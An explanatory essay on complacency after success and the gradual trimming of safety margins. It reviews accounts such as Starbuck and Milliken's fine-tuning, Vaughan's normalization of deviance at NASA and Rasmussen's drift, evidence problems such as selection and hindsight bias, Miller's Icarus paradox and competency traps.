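# Complacency after success and the trimming of safety margins during long safe periods

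## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

Complacency after success is a recurring explanation for disasters in safety science, management research and accident investigation reports. In this account, a hazardous activity goes well for a long time, so the people in charge come to trust it, spend less on guarding against its dangers and turn to other business, and eventually it fails badly. Writers have applied this explanation to space shuttles, railways and banks, and more recently to companies that develop AI.

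The British psychologist James Reason tells it in a few lines in *In Search of Safety*, the last chapter of his book *The Human Contribution*. A serious loss or a frightening escape pushes an organization to improve its protections. The improvement often fades, because managers "forget to be afraid" and move their limited resources back from protection to production. The claim has four links, and any one of them could be false while the others hold:

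1. A run of safe outcomes raises people's confidence in the system.
2. Greater confidence leads them to accept smaller safety margins or to pay less attention.
3. Smaller margins or less attention raise the failure rate.
4. Nobody notices the rise until an accident happens.

A *safety margin* is the distance people keep between normal operation and failure, in strength, testing, staffing, time or redundancy (spare equipment that takes over when something breaks). A driver keeps one by staying three seconds behind the car ahead. Engineers often express the margin as a number. *The 1.5 & 1.4 Ultimate Factors of Safety for Aircraft & Spacecraft* (Modlin and Zipay, 2014) traces the history of two such numbers, each a multiple of the greatest load the structure should meet in service. A *safe record* is a period without a serious accident, though it may include smaller problems, as in ten years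 of commuting with a few scraped bumpers. A *near miss* is an event that ends without serious harm but could easily have caused it, as when a driver brakes hard and stops a hand's width from a cyclist. *Production pressure* is demand for speed, output or lower cost that competes with safety work, as when a courier's pay depends on parcels per hour. The *failure rate* is the probability of serious failure per use, launch or period, such as a driver's chance of a bad crash on any one trip.

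*Challenger* (Starbuck and Milliken, 1988) builds a theory around the loss of that space shuttle and uses *fine-tuning* to mean the stepwise adjustment of a working system to cut cost or raise output. This is unrelated to the fine-tuning of an AI model, which means training it further.

Suppose that after ten good years the driver follows at one second instead of three, and her chance of a serious crash rises tenfold, from one in a million trips to one in a hundred thousand. She still has a 99.5 percent chance of getting through a year of 500 trips without one. Reason (1998), in *Achieving a safe culture*, explains why organizations also fail to notice such risks, using organizational theorist Karl Weick's description of safety as a "dynamic non-event". Keeping a plant uneventful takes constant work, but an absence of accidents draws no attention. People then presume the plant will stay uneventful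 if they carry on as before.

One of Reason's examples comes from the Royal Navy. Between the early 1860s and the late 1880s, when the navy had no major power to fight, captains won promotion by keeping their ships shiny. Crews took watertight doors off their hinges and polished them until they no longer kept water out. Captains even bought paint with their own money, so saving money cannot have been the motive.

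Trimming safety margins leads to an accident less often than the story suggests. Marcus and Nichols (1999), in *On the Edge*, reviewed studies of American nuclear plants, which operate under close inspection. Plants with more "significant events" (the regulator's category for problems such as degraded safety equipment and unplanned releases of radioactivity) also had more violations, and plants with more major violations produced less power. Managers are less likely to ignore lost output than an inspector. Plants on the regulator's watch list raised their average spending on operations and maintenance by 77 percent in the late 1980s, against 36 percent at comparison plants. Marcus and Nichols conclude that an organization drifting toward the edge may have an accident, may recover fully, or may settle somewhat closer to the edge than it began. In Starbuck and Milliken's theory, by contrast,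 fine-tuning continues until a serious failure.

### Four rival explanations

A smaller margin followed by an accident does not establish that complacency was at work. Several other histories look much the same from outside.

**Money or competition forced the cut.** Marcus and Nichols describe financial strain or cuts before four famous accidents. The utility that owned Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear plant that partly melted down in 1979, had poor earnings and an austerity program. The Bhopal pesticide plant in India had lost money three years in a row, and its managers had laid off workers and put off maintenance. NASA had reduced quality control staff at one of its centers from 615 to 88 before the *Challenger* accident, and Exxon had eliminated the jobs of nine top safety officials before the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. Managers could have made these cuts while still believing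 the danger was real. Across 74 nuclear plants between 1980 and 1985, low returns in one period also preceded a higher number of significant events in the next, although Marcus and Nichols urge caution because the analysis had many variables and few plants.

If confidence drives the cuts to safety margins, they should follow safe years even in a company with plenty of money, whereas if money drives them, they should follow lean years even where the safety record is poor. In practice the two can work together, as when a company makes a cut because its budget is tight and justifies it by pointing to its clean safety record.

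**People who knew the hazard left.** The austerity program at Three Mile Island's owner included early retirements. When an engineer who remembers why a rule exists retires, a successor may drop the rule without ever having grown more confident. Evidence for this explanation would include who proposed the cut and whether it came soon after a wave of departures. A cut proposed by long-serving staff who cite their own years of smooth running fits the complacency account much better.

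A cut to a safety margin can be a reasonable response to good evidence. Part of any margin covers what engineers don't know. In the 1920s and early 1930s, according to Modlin and Zipay, designers distributed loads over an aircraft's wing without considering aerodynamics. Once engineers understand the loads better, they can sometimes remove material without making the aircraft more likely to break. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) treats the step from "no disaster so far" to "safe" as logically invalid. A good record doesn't prove safety, but it is some evidence of it. A procedure that has worked ten thousand times deserves more trust than one that has worked ten times, provided that conditions have stayed the same. Telling learning from complacency requires knowing whether anyone measured the remaining margin and whether the failure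 rate rose.

An accident after a long safe period may be bad luck. Reason observes that a well-run organization can have a terrible accident and a badly run one can escape for years. Suppose 200 plants each have a steady one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster every year. Over thirty years about six of them will have one, on average after some fifteen clean years, though the risk at every plant never changed. A long quiet period before a disaster is therefore not a sign of complacency by itself, since rare accidents usually follow long quiet periods even when the risk is constant.

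### What each kind of evidence can settle

Theory can show that the four links fit together and can generate predictions to check. It can't show how often the process occurs, and a theory in which organizations trim safety margins until they have a failure is hard to refute by observing organizations that have not had one yet.

Researchers can randomly assign some participants in an experiment to a run of safe outcomes, which isolates the run's effect on confidence and caution. But participants usually play for small stakes over a short time, which is very different from how a utility forms habits over two decades.

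Archival statistics cover many organizations, including those that had no accident, so researchers can use them to check whether trouble becomes more common after good years. These statistics seldom record what managers believed. Marcus and Nichols make this complaint about an economist's study of airlines, which linked low profits to more accidents without direct evidence that the less profitable carriers had cut corners on maintenance.

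Accident investigators can find out what people believed, because they can demand memos and take testimony. In an appendix to the Presidential Commission's report on the *Challenger* accident, the physicist Richard Feynman complained that NASA took the success of earlier flights "as evidence of safety". But such an investigation covers only one organization, and everyone involved already knows the outcome.

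Company documents, such as an AI developer's published safety framework (its rules on which tests and safeguards a model needs before use or release), have the advantage of being written before any accident, but they don't clearly show why a policy changed. Barkett and colleagues apply to AI the sociologist Diane Vaughan's idea of the normalization of deviance, in which a group starts treating departures from its own standard as normal because no disaster followed. They concede that loosened policies and the departures of safety staff are equally consistent with this and with organizations learning under difficult conditions. They offer a partial test, which is that revisions due to learning should follow new safety information, while those due to drift should follow moves by competitors.

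### Cases chosen because they ended in disaster

Most of what people know about complacency comes from disasters, and even very careful investigation cannot correct the resulting bias. Surfing Complexity's *The perils of outcome-based analysis* (2024) uses road deaths to illustrate the problem. Drunk drivers figure in 32 percent of fatal crashes in the United States, so sober drivers account for the other 68 percent. Anyone who looked only at fatal crashes would conclude that driving sober was twice as dangerous as driving drunk, because they would be leaving out the sober drivers who got home safely.

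The political scientist Barbara Geddes examined a real case of this error in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990). Scholars had concluded that repressing labor unions helps poor countries grow, based on fast growers such as Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, all of which had tame or repressed unions. Geddes scored developing countries on repression from 1 to 4 and compared the scores with growth between 1960 and 1982. In a sample of East Asian countries, repression accounted for 56 percent of the variation in growth. In a much larger sample that included slow growers, it accounted for 7 percent, and more repression went with slightly lower growth. Many stagnant countries had repressed their unions too. She concludes that a researcher who studies only cases with the outcome collects half the information needed, because nobody has checked whether the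 other cases share the supposed cause.

The same arithmetic applies to safety margins. If 800 of 1,000 plants trimmed a margin after a good spell, and trimming is harmless, so that every plant has a 1 percent chance of disaster, we would expect ten disasters, about eight of them at plants that trimmed. If trimming instead doubles the risk, we would expect eighteen disasters, sixteen of them at plants that trimmed. The share of disasters preceded by trimming rises only from 80 to 89 percent, a difference too small to detect in a dozen famous accidents. Data on the 982 or more plants that had no disaster would settle the question, but few people write books about those plants. *Sociotechnical attributes of safe and unsafe work systems*, an article comparing the two kinds of system, likewise observes that averted accidents and long stretches of safe operation have received less attention from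 researchers than accidents have.

Studying only the companies that survived biases the results in the opposite direction. Risky cost-cutting can look like good management because the companies it ruined are missing from the sample.

A single disaster can still be useful as evidence. Geddes notes that her simple comparison cannot disprove the link between repression and growth. A well-documented case can also establish that the mechanism exists, by showing that at least one manager pointed to a clean record and dropped a test because of it. Barkett and colleagues claim no more than this for their three case studies. They picked the cases for the richness of the records, and write that the cases show how the dynamics operate and "not how often they end in failure".

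### Hindsight

Knowing an outcome also changes how people judge the events that led to it. In Fischhoff's classic study, *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, people who learned the outcome of an event judged that outcome to have been more likely all along. They also changed their minds about which facts had mattered, and they were largely unaware of either effect. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one successful replication, with 890 participants and a medium-sized effect, and two failures. The wider literature is much larger and more favorable. *Complexity in simulation-based education* reports hindsight bias across ages, cultures and professions, and cites a review that found over 800 articles on it.

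Hindsight may harm accident research most by changing which facts seem to matter. After a disaster, an old memo about a leaking seal becomes the key document, although it had been one of hundreds about things that never went wrong. *Sailing Too Close to the Wind?*, an article on drift in healthcare, says that early warnings are found after seemingly all major accidents. That may be so, but a thorough search of almost any large organization would also find warnings.

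A related error, outcome bias, affects how people judge the decision itself. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues told 692 people about a man with a heart condition who could gain five years of life from an operation that kills 8 percent of patients. Half read that the operation succeeded and half that it failed. Those who read that it failed rated the same decision to operate roughly 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations worse. Even people who said that outcomes should not count rated it lower after a failure. The management scholar Jerker Denrell remarks in a 2004 article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business that, in business, people see visionary management in a decision that turned out well and recklessness in one that turned out badly.

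Outcome bias also affects which cases people study. Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025), in *Investigators are human too*, gave 212 people descriptions of three hospital incidents and varied only what happened to the patient. When the patient died, participants rated the staff as more responsible, and their rating of the importance of an investigation rose from 4.09 to 4.73 on a five-point scale. People with expertise in patient safety still showed the bias, though less strongly. A near miss is thus less likely to be documented in detail than a death with the same causes. Budgets, test reports and minutes from before an accident are less affected because the people who wrote them did not know the outcome, but the investigator who chooses which of them to quote does.

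## How engineers and managers reduce a safety margin step by step

In Starbuck and Milliken's theory, a safety margin can shrink without anyone being careless, as engineers and managers do their jobs, try to learn from experience and make changes they can defend. The process starts with the conclusions they draw when something works.

After a successful rocket flight, people might conclude that it gives no information about the next one. Feynman argued along these lines in his appendix on *Challenger*, comparing the shuttle to Russian roulette, where surviving one pull of the trigger is little comfort before the next. People might also conclude that success makes failure more likely, because teams that keep succeeding relax and economize, while teams that have just failed look for faults. Or they might expect more success, because the flight suggests that the design is sound and the staff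 are competent.

Any of these can be correct. If the chance of failure is known and fixed, another success doesn't change it. If the chance is unknown and the rocket stays the same, a success is mild evidence that the chance is low. But if people respond to success by altering the rocket, the chance of failure may go up. Starbuck and Milliken argue that past successes change what decision-makers believe about the odds, and a manager who has come to expect success has a reason to trim the margin. An organization that acts on the belief that success makes further success more likely can therefore make failure more likely.

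### A sound reason for every cut

Engineers and managers have goals that partly conflict. An engineer who isn't sure how strong a part must be learns to make it much stronger than the calculations require. A manager has to cut costs and get more use out of the equipment, and a margin that nobody has ever needed looks like wasted money. Both views are reasonable. When the manager asks after twenty flights why an extra inspection is needed, the engineer can point to fewer unknowns than before, and the inspection has found nothing on a growing number of flights.

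A hypothetical launch company replaces a valve after every flight. After fifteen flights, none of the old valves has shown any wear, so the company starts replacing them every second flight. The following year it switches to a cheaper seal that passes the same tests. Then a scheduler cuts a two-day check to one day because it has never turned up a fault. Someone reviewing each decision separately would probably approve all three. But whoever approved the longer valve interval assumed the original seal and a two-day check, and the company has since changed both.

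Acclimatization, or growing used to a warning sign because it has recurred without harm, removes one possible reason to reverse the cuts. The first time a valve comes back scorched, the company may stop flying until it knows why. By the sixth time, the staff consider scorching normal, because they have evidence from six flights that a scorched valve still works.

Companies also make many small changes at once, and then nobody can tell what each one did. If the next launch succeeds, the new valve interval, the seal and the shorter check all seem safe, though one of them may be harmful and the rest of the system may be compensating for it. Counting failures won't separate their effects, because detecting a rise in the failure rate from 0.10 to 0.11 percent at the usual statistical standards would take about 1.6 million launches under each arrangement. Ground tests can reveal far more for the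 money, but a confident company also spends less on testing.

So people treat every success as evidence for the latest cut, and they either fix small problems quickly or get used to them. Starbuck and Milliken conclude that fine-tuning continues until a serious failure occurs, because only then does a manager have a reason to say that the previous cuts went too far. That is probably too strong, since an inspector, an insurer or a stubborn engineer can sometimes stop a cut, and some of the American nuclear plants in the earlier evidence ran into trouble and then spent heavily to recover.

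In practice, engineers are also not always more cautious than managers. NASA (2013) recounts in its own magazine that systems engineering added layers of cross-checks and reviews that made space vehicles both more dependable and more expensive, and that engineers and managers both cut back under pressure to lower costs. According to the same article, Wernher von Braun's team achieved very high reliability with the Saturn rockets without those layers, but its members had stayed together for nearly four decades and had learned their trade through thirty years of tests and frequent failures. People who join a program after its troubles are over come to it without that experience and have mostly seen it work.

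### An illustration with invented numbers

A calculation with made-up numbers helps show why the people involved might not notice the rising risk. A rocket starts with a 0.1 percent chance of failure per launch. Each clean launch leads to one more cut in the safety margin, and each cut raises the failure rate by a tenth of its current value. The failure rate at launch *n* is 0.1 percent × 1.1^(n−1), which doubles roughly every seven launches.

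| Launch | Failure rate at that launch | Chance the record is still clean afterward | Same chance with no cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.24% | 98.4% | 99.0% |
| 25 | 0.98% | 90.6% | 97.5% |
| 35 | 2.6% | 76.1% | 96.6% |
| 45 | 6.6% | 48.1% | 95.6% |

By launch 25 the failure rate is about 1 percent, ten times what it was at the start, yet about nine in ten such companies would still have had no failures. A company that had cut nothing would have a clean record only slightly more often, so 25 successful launches are weak evidence of whether a company has been cutting. Half of the companies making these cuts would have had a failure by launch 45, compared with launch 693 if they had made no cuts.

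These results depend heavily on the size of the step. If each cut raised the rate by 5 percent, the median first failure would come at launch 74, and at 20 percent it would come at launch 27. If each cut raised the rate by 10 percent but the company stopped cutting after launch 25, holding the rate at about 1 percent, the median would be around launch 86. Investigators could describe any of these histories as a slide into complacency, even the last, in which the company made its final cut about sixty launches before the disaster.

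### When the standard itself moves

Vaughan, in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, describes how a margin can shrink without anyone deciding to cut it. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she had been looking for an organization that broke its own rules, and NASA seemed to fit. She worked through the archive of the *Challenger* inquiry, including more than 9,000 pages of testimony, and concluded that the managers whom the commission accused of violating rules had followed them.

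Engineers had not predicted that hot gas would damage the rubber O-ring seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. When damage appeared on a flight, the group responsible first classed it as an increased risk. It then ran tests and calculations, found a cause that seemed peculiar to that flight, fixed it, and reclassified the damage as acceptable. That decision became the baseline for judging the next case. Because most launches had no anomalies, each new anomaly looked like a separate, local problem. Over the years the group increased the amount of damage it would accept, and each step looked logical at the time. This process, called the normalization of deviance, reduced the safety margin by widening people's idea of normal operation.

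Vaughan attributes the group's verdict lasting for years largely to conformity. NASA's engineers had to be scientifically rigorous, keep to budget and schedule, and follow correct procedure. Because they had taken every required step, they trusted the result, even though they didn't understand why the boosters worked as they did. Reviewers higher up were supposed to catch mistakes, and they questioned the engineers aggressively. But the shuttle had 60 million parts, and the reviewers could challenge only what the working group showed them. Vaughan calls this *structural secrecy*, because the organization's size and specialization hid the trend even though no individual was hiding anything.

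Vaughan's account matters to regulators because heavier penalties should deter managers who weigh the gains from cutting margins against the likely penalty, but not people who believe they are following the rules. She cites the criminologist Peter Grabosky's analysis of 17 cases of misconduct by public organizations, only two of which showed careful weighing of costs and benefits. Her evidence about NASA is unusually rich, but it comes from one organization, and she knew from the outset which seals mattered.

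### Drift without overconfidence

The Danish safety researcher Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, explains shrinking margins without assuming that people hold any belief about success. In this account, everyday work is movement inside a space with three edges, beyond which the company goes bankrupt, staff won't accept the workload, or the work is unsafe. People constantly try small variations in how they work, which Rasmussen likens to the random motion of gas molecules. Managers push these variations toward lower cost, and staff push them toward less effort. Both pushes lead away from the first two edges and so, very likely, toward the unsafe one. Safety campaigns push the other way, but they work only as long as someone keeps them up.

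People fail to see the edge of safe operation because hazardous systems have several layers of protection. When one layer lapses, nothing happens because the others hold. How far one department can safely cut its margin therefore depends on which protections other departments have already let lapse. Rasmussen's example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. His diagram of the accident traces contributions from the ship's design, the loading of trucks, the number of passengers, the layout of the harbors, the timetable and the crew's working pattern. Different people had been economizing on their own parts of the operation, and none of them could see all of it. He concludes that if someone had prevented the final error, a different one would very likely have set off the accident later.

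Adding margin may therefore not help for long, because in this view people use up the extra margin. Rasmussen believes they have done so with radar and anti-lock brakes. He prefers to make the limit of safe operation visible and let people practise working near it, which he thinks may be both cheaper and safer than a generous margin that shrinks unpredictably. By this reasoning, some cuts are improvements if the people making them know where the limit is.

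*Going Solid*, an article on patient safety, adds to the picture a line that members of an organization agree not to cross, set short of the unsafe edge. Deliberately crossing it breaks the organization's norms, and anyone who finds that work has strayed over it tries at once to bring the work back. When there are no accidents, work far inside the line tends to drift toward it, because staying far away takes too much money or effort. This suggests that a margin may shrink for a while and then settle. Whether the settled position is safe depends on where the organization has drawn the line, and a group can move the line without noticing, as the history of the boosters shows.

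Reason's account of how safety effort fades in quiet periods also predicts which industries should suffer most. Miners and building workers can see what might kill them, so they stay somewhat wary even on a badly run site. Operators of a nuclear plant or an airliner work at a distance from the hazard, behind many layers of protection, and seldom see an accident. Reason pictures these layers as slices of Swiss cheese whose holes open, close and move, with a disaster occurring when the holes line up. Some gaps will always escape notice, but Reason puts more weight on what an organization does about the gaps it knows about. Shortly before Barings Bank collapsed, its London managers noticed that tens of millions of pounds were unaccounted for in the Singapore office. The group treasurer later admitted there was no excuse for leaving the matter, adding, "But there was always something else more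 pressing."

The problem at Barings did not alarm anyone enough, and nobody had to calculate that the risk was low or revise a standard for this to happen. Reason recommends collecting reports of near misses and making regular checks, so that people have something to worry about when there are no accidents. He also cites the Soviet nuclear industry as a warning. It kept its accidents secret for 35 years, even from its own engineers, so its safe record was partly an illusion.

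### Where the predictions differ

All four accounts fit a disaster with a long run-up, so telling them apart takes other evidence, such as the timing of cuts. Starbuck and Milliken's account ties cuts to good safety years. Rasmussen's ties them to pressure on money and effort, so a recent scare should only slow them. The tentative link between low returns and later safety problems at nuclear plants fits Rasmussen's account somewhat better. The Victorian navy's polished doors fit it worse, since polishing them saved neither money nor effort.

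The accounts also differ on how small troubles affect caution. Under Starbuck and Milliken's acclimatization, and even more in Vaughan's account, a fault that keeps recurring without harm makes people less cautious. Reason expects reports of incidents and near misses to keep people wary. Both could be true if the effect depends on whether people see the event as a narrow escape or as proof that the system can cope. Testing this requires experiments, because an accident report cannot show how the same people would have seen the event under other conditions.

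On Vaughan's account, a compliance audit could find no violations right up to the disaster, but Rasmussen expects auditors to find them in safe and unsafe plants alike, because real work never matches written instructions exactly. He points out that civil servants can go on strike by working according to the rules, and that researchers have repeatedly found operators modifying instructions even in nuclear plants. Audit results would then be a poor guide to how close an organization is to disaster, and an investigator can always find a broken rule after an accident.

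Starbuck and Milliken say a serious failure stops the gradual reduction of safety margins. Vaughan thinks several lesser signals could have shaken the group's confidence in the boosters, such as damage on every flight from a common cause, a visible pattern, or all the changes arriving at once. That makes gradual decline more dangerous than sudden decline, even when both lead to the same condition. Rasmussen would look for a visible boundary, and Reason for steady information about near misses.

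### What the theory leaves open

Starbuck and Milliken do not say how fast margins shrink or how an outsider could recognize an organization that is about to stop reducing them. A simulation of a similar process has to specify many more details. *Model documentation Confidence Trap Resubmission*, the technical supplement to a 2024 simulation study of man-made disasters, describes a model of an operator and its regulator that uses 30 equations and 43 parameters.

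In the model, a new plant begins with frequent ordinary failures, which become rarer as engineers learn from them. Perceived risk lags behind the failure rate, moving in each period a fraction of the way toward the level that recent failures suggest. As perceived risk falls, the regulator trusts the operator more and agrees to a smaller capacity for preventing disasters. Meanwhile, the operator trades safety for productivity, and the industry's standards stop changing because there are few failures to prompt revisions. A disaster happens when its likelihood exceeds the remaining capacity to prevent it.

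People see fewer routine breakdowns and conclude that a catastrophe is less likely, although the two may have different causes. The simulation assumes this mistake, so it shows that the mistake is enough to start the cycle when the other equations hold, but not that real regulators make it. Unlike Starbuck and Milliken, the modelers also assume that the operator's drift slows as productivity approaches its target and stops when it gets there. A different target or delay would produce a different history, and a theory stated only in words would fit all of them.

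The theory is weaker for fitting every case. When a company trims its margin and has no accident, a defender can still reply that the accident hasn't come yet. In the illustration above, that reply would be reasonable for nine companies in ten after 25 launches. The *Challenger* disaster can't settle the matter, because Vaughan built her theory from it, as did Starbuck and Milliken. Geurts, in a student thesis about how writers cite the disaster, suggests that authors may pick out the parts of the story that suit their favorite theories. The thesis is slight evidence, but the temptation to do this is obvious with an archive of some 200,000 documents.

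A fairer test would record margins before anyone knows the outcome. Researchers would note each cut and its proposers' stated reason, then compare how often cuts follow safe periods and troubled ones when budgets are similar. It would count heavily against Starbuck and Milliken if organizations kept their margins through long runs of success, or if cuts left the failure rate no higher. A cut need not raise the failure rate. Removing an unreliable part, for example, saves money and lowers the risk, and aviation has reduced some margins under rules that require measurement first.

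Drift is hard to measure even in software, where records are plentiful. Krasnovsky (2026), in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen*, points out that many useful signals are shares of a total, such as how a team divides its effort. If testing falls from 30 percent of a team's time to 20 percent, the team may have cut its testing, or it may be doing the same amount alongside a lot of new work. Standard anomaly detection methods can confuse a harmless trade-off of this kind with a build-up of risk. The structure of software also changes so often that a monitoring scheme can go out of date before the rare failure it was meant to predict.

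## The Icarus paradox and competency traps

Management researchers also explain how success leads to failure, though mostly in companies that lose money or shrink rather than companies that have accidents. In *The Icarus Paradox* (1990) and a 1992 article of the same name, Danny Miller argued that outstanding companies decline because they carry the strengths behind their success too far. The title refers to the Greek myth in which Icarus's wings of feathers and wax worked so well that he flew close enough to the sun to melt the wax.

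According to Miller, when a company finds a formula that works, its managers do more of it, promote the people who are good at it, and neglect everything else. This works for a while, so it is hard to tell when refining the formula has turned into overdoing it. Miller describes four kinds of strong company and how each becomes a caricature of itself.

| Path | Strength at the start | Excess at the end | What drives it |
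|---|---|---|---|
| Focusing | Careful engineering or tight cost control | Perfecting details that customers don't care about | Engineers and production staff judge everything by technical standards |
| Venturing | Skillful growth, often by buying companies | Buying into industries the managers don't understand | Ambitious executives trust their financial controls to work anywhere |
| Inventing | Original products from strong research | Grand projects that are too expensive or too far ahead of demand | Scientists chase the next breakthrough |
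| Decoupling | Strong marketing and well-known brands | A muddled range of stale products | Salespeople rely on image and lose touch with design and production |

### ITT's rise and break-up

ITT, an American telecommunications company, took the venturing path. Harold Geneen, an accountant who became its head in 1959, demanded detailed reports from managers around the world and applied the same financial controls to every business ITT bought, including hotels, car rental, house building and insurance. According to Time's *The Clubby World of ITT*, sales grew from $765 million in 1959 to $7.3 billion, and its workforce reached almost 400,000 people in 67 countries. That is about 21 percent sales growth a year for twelve years. Time's *ITT's Big Conglomerate of Troubles* reports that operating profit rose fourteenfold over the same period but earnings per share rose far less, because ITT had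 issued so much new stock to pay for its acquisitions.

By 1977, when Geneen stepped back to chair the board, ITT had 240 profit centers and its insurance business was losing money on underwriting. *The dismantling of Harold Geneen's ITT* (Loomis and Burke, 2011) describes how the next two chief executives preferred selling businesses to buying them. ITT split into three companies in 1995 and announced another three-way split in 2010. The part that was to keep the name had less than 4 percent of the company's 1971 revenue, adjusted for inflation.

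The case fits Miller's path, but other explanations fit it too. An antitrust settlement in 1971 had already made ITT sell several companies and, as Time reported, barred it from major purchases in the United States. Conglomerates also went out of fashion. Financial History (2026) counts only two industrial conglomerates left in the S&P 500, one of which is splitting up. The Independent's *Control freaks or trust in people?* blames an obsession with financial controls more than the sprawl. Shrinking is also not the same as failing, because a business that ITT sold or spun off could carry on under another owner.

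Geneen was not complacent in the everyday sense either, since he spent long days in meetings and read reports in the car. According to the Irish Times' *Success may be the very cause of failure*, Miller blames failure on too much activity of the wrong kind rather than on apathy.

### How Miller chose the companies

In *Review of The Icarus Paradox by its Nostalgic Author*, Miller (2017) recalls that after about fifteen years of research on successful and unsuccessful types of companies, he realized that each unsuccessful type looked like an exaggerated version of a successful one. He drew four paths from the successful types to the unsuccessful ones, then listed companies that might have followed them. He wrote the chapters on the paths in a week each, filling in the details from *Fortune* articles, other cases and business biographies.

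Anyone who works in this order will find examples. Geddes's objection to studies of fast-growing countries also applies here, because the book cannot show how many companies pushed a winning formula just as hard and kept winning. Miller did later test parts of the idea in academic work. He also says he was never very happy with the book's advice on avoiding the trap, because there is no easy way to talk a star manager out of a formula that has produced great results.

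### How a worse method keeps winning

Miller blames decline on "superstitious learning". Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, use the term for cases in which people feel strongly that experience has taught them something but have misjudged which actions caused the result. In very good times, only an exceptionally bad method leads to failure, so a company that always succeeds will grow attached to whatever it happens to be doing.

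A *competency trap* is a different mistake, because here people read their results correctly. They get better at a method by using it, so their results reflect both the method's quality and their practice with it. If they start with an inferior method and do well, they use it more and never practice a better one enough to make it worthwhile.

Levitt and March cite research on aircraft production showing that labor costs fall with practice. If the first airframe costs *C₁* in labor, the *n*th costs about *C₁ × n^(−a)*, where *a* measures how fast people learn. Each doubling of the number of airframes built therefore cuts the labor cost of an airframe by the same percentage.

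Suppose a crew inspects pipes with a hand gauge. Its first inspection took 100 minutes, each doubling of experience cuts the time by 10 percent, and the crew has now done 64 inspections. The company then buys an equally thorough scanner. The first scan takes 80 minutes and the time falls at the same rate, so with equal practice the scanner always takes 20 percent less time.

| Inspections since the switch | Minutes with the scanner | Minutes if the crew had kept the gauge |
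|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0 | 53.0 |
| 4 | 64.8 | 52.7 |
| 16 | 52.5 | 51.4 |
| 32 | 47.2 | 50.0 |
| 64 | 42.5 | 47.8 |

A supervisor who allows a trial of four inspections will find the gauge faster in all four. The scanner becomes faster only at the twentieth inspection, when the crew is about two hours behind, and it takes about 60 inspections to recover the lost time. If the crew returns to the gauge after a short trial, the trap deepens. After another 64 inspections with the gauge, a crew starting fresh on the scanner would need 39 inspections to catch up.

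Levitt and March point out that people are unlikely to stay with the old method if the new one is much better. A scanner that took 50 minutes the first time would beat the old method at once. Learning the new method quickly also helps. If each doubling of the number of inspections cut the scanner's time by 20 percent, it would beat the old method by the fourth inspection. But people who quickly learn to favor one method are more likely to be trapped, because they settle before giving the alternatives a fair chance. Levitt and March's own examples of the trap are the standard typewriter keyboard and the gasoline engine.

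March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, treats this as part of a wider problem of balance between *exploitation* and *exploration*. Exploitation means getting better at what one already does, and exploration means trying alternatives. They compete because time spent exploring slows improvement at the current method, and that improvement makes exploring less attractive. The rewards of exploitation also tend to come sooner and more reliably. But organizations can explore too much. *Juggling paradoxical goals* (2026) notes that in an industrial research department, this can hurt efficiency and make it hard to turn ideas into products.

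In *The Myopia of Learning* (1993), Levinthal and March write that people who learn from experience tend to overlook the distant future, effects in distant places, and failures. They also observe that success lifts the managers associated with it into powerful positions, where their power tends to last. As a result, the person who would have to approve abandoning an old method may have built a career on it.

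Their discussion of buffers suggests that a bigger safety margin is not always better. A stock of half-finished parts between two stages of a factory keeps trouble at one stage from spreading and makes its cause easier to find, but it also hides the trouble from everyone else. Advocates of lean production remove such stocks partly to expose problems. Cutting a margin can therefore help an organization learn, provided the faults it exposes lead to tolerable failures, such as a late delivery, rather than a ruptured pressure vessel.

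### Airlines, truckers and students

Audia, Locke and Smith (2000), in *The Paradox of Success*, tested whether success makes companies stick to old strategies when conditions change. They studied two American industries that the government deregulated, which avoids choosing companies because they had declined. They followed 25 airlines for five years before and five years after deregulation in 1978, and 125 trucking companies for the same periods around 1980.

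They measured success as return on sales compared with the industry's median. For persistence they took seven ratios in each industry, such as an airline's marketing expenses per mile or a trucker's average length of haul, and measured how little these varied after deregulation. Companies that had been one standard deviation more profitable than average were 0.83 standard deviations more persistent among the airlines and 0.24 among the truckers, after adjustment for size, market diversity and a change of chief executive. More persistent companies then saw their profitability fall further relative to the industry. That link was strong among the airlines (−0.82) and weak among the truckers (−0.13, borderline significant).

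In the laboratory study, 168 graduating business students ran a simulated cell phone company. For the first eight of 13 simulated years, the best strategy was to expand aggressively and keep raising spending on advertising and sales staff. Deregulation and slower growth then made price cuts and alliances the better strategy. The experimenters randomly gave students more or less advice at the start, which produced low, moderate and high success. Students in the more successful groups were more likely to keep raising advertising and sales spending at the old pace (0.40), and those who did so lost more profit (−0.74).

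The experimenters also found that successful students were more satisfied, set higher goals, and had more confidence in their own abilities and a stronger belief in their current strategy. They bought as much information as the others, but less of it from executives who had criticized them. Their goals rose, so they were not coasting, and any complacency was about whether their strategy was right.

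The lab results have two weaknesses. The more successful students had received more detailed advice in favor of the strategy that later failed, so they may have persisted because they trusted the advice rather than because they had succeeded. The programmers had also written the simulation to make the old strategy stop working, so we can learn little from the students' losses about how often persistence hurts real companies.

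A bigger problem for the company data is regression to the mean. Profits over any five years depend partly on luck, and the most profitable companies have usually had unusually good luck, so their profits will tend to fall back toward the average whatever they do. Audia and colleagues did not hold past profits constant when they estimated the effect of persistence on later decline, but their published correlations allow a rough check. Among the truckers, past profitability had a correlation of −0.44 with the later change in profitability and 0.25 with persistence. Those two links alone would produce a correlation of −0.11 between persistence and the change in profitability. The actual figure was −0.12, so regression to the mean could explain nearly all of it. Among the airlines, the same calculation gives −0.24 against an actual −0.39. Persistence may therefore have had some effect there,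 but 25 airlines are too few to say much. The sample also leaves out airlines that lost their certification before the ten years were up, so the worst failures may be missing.

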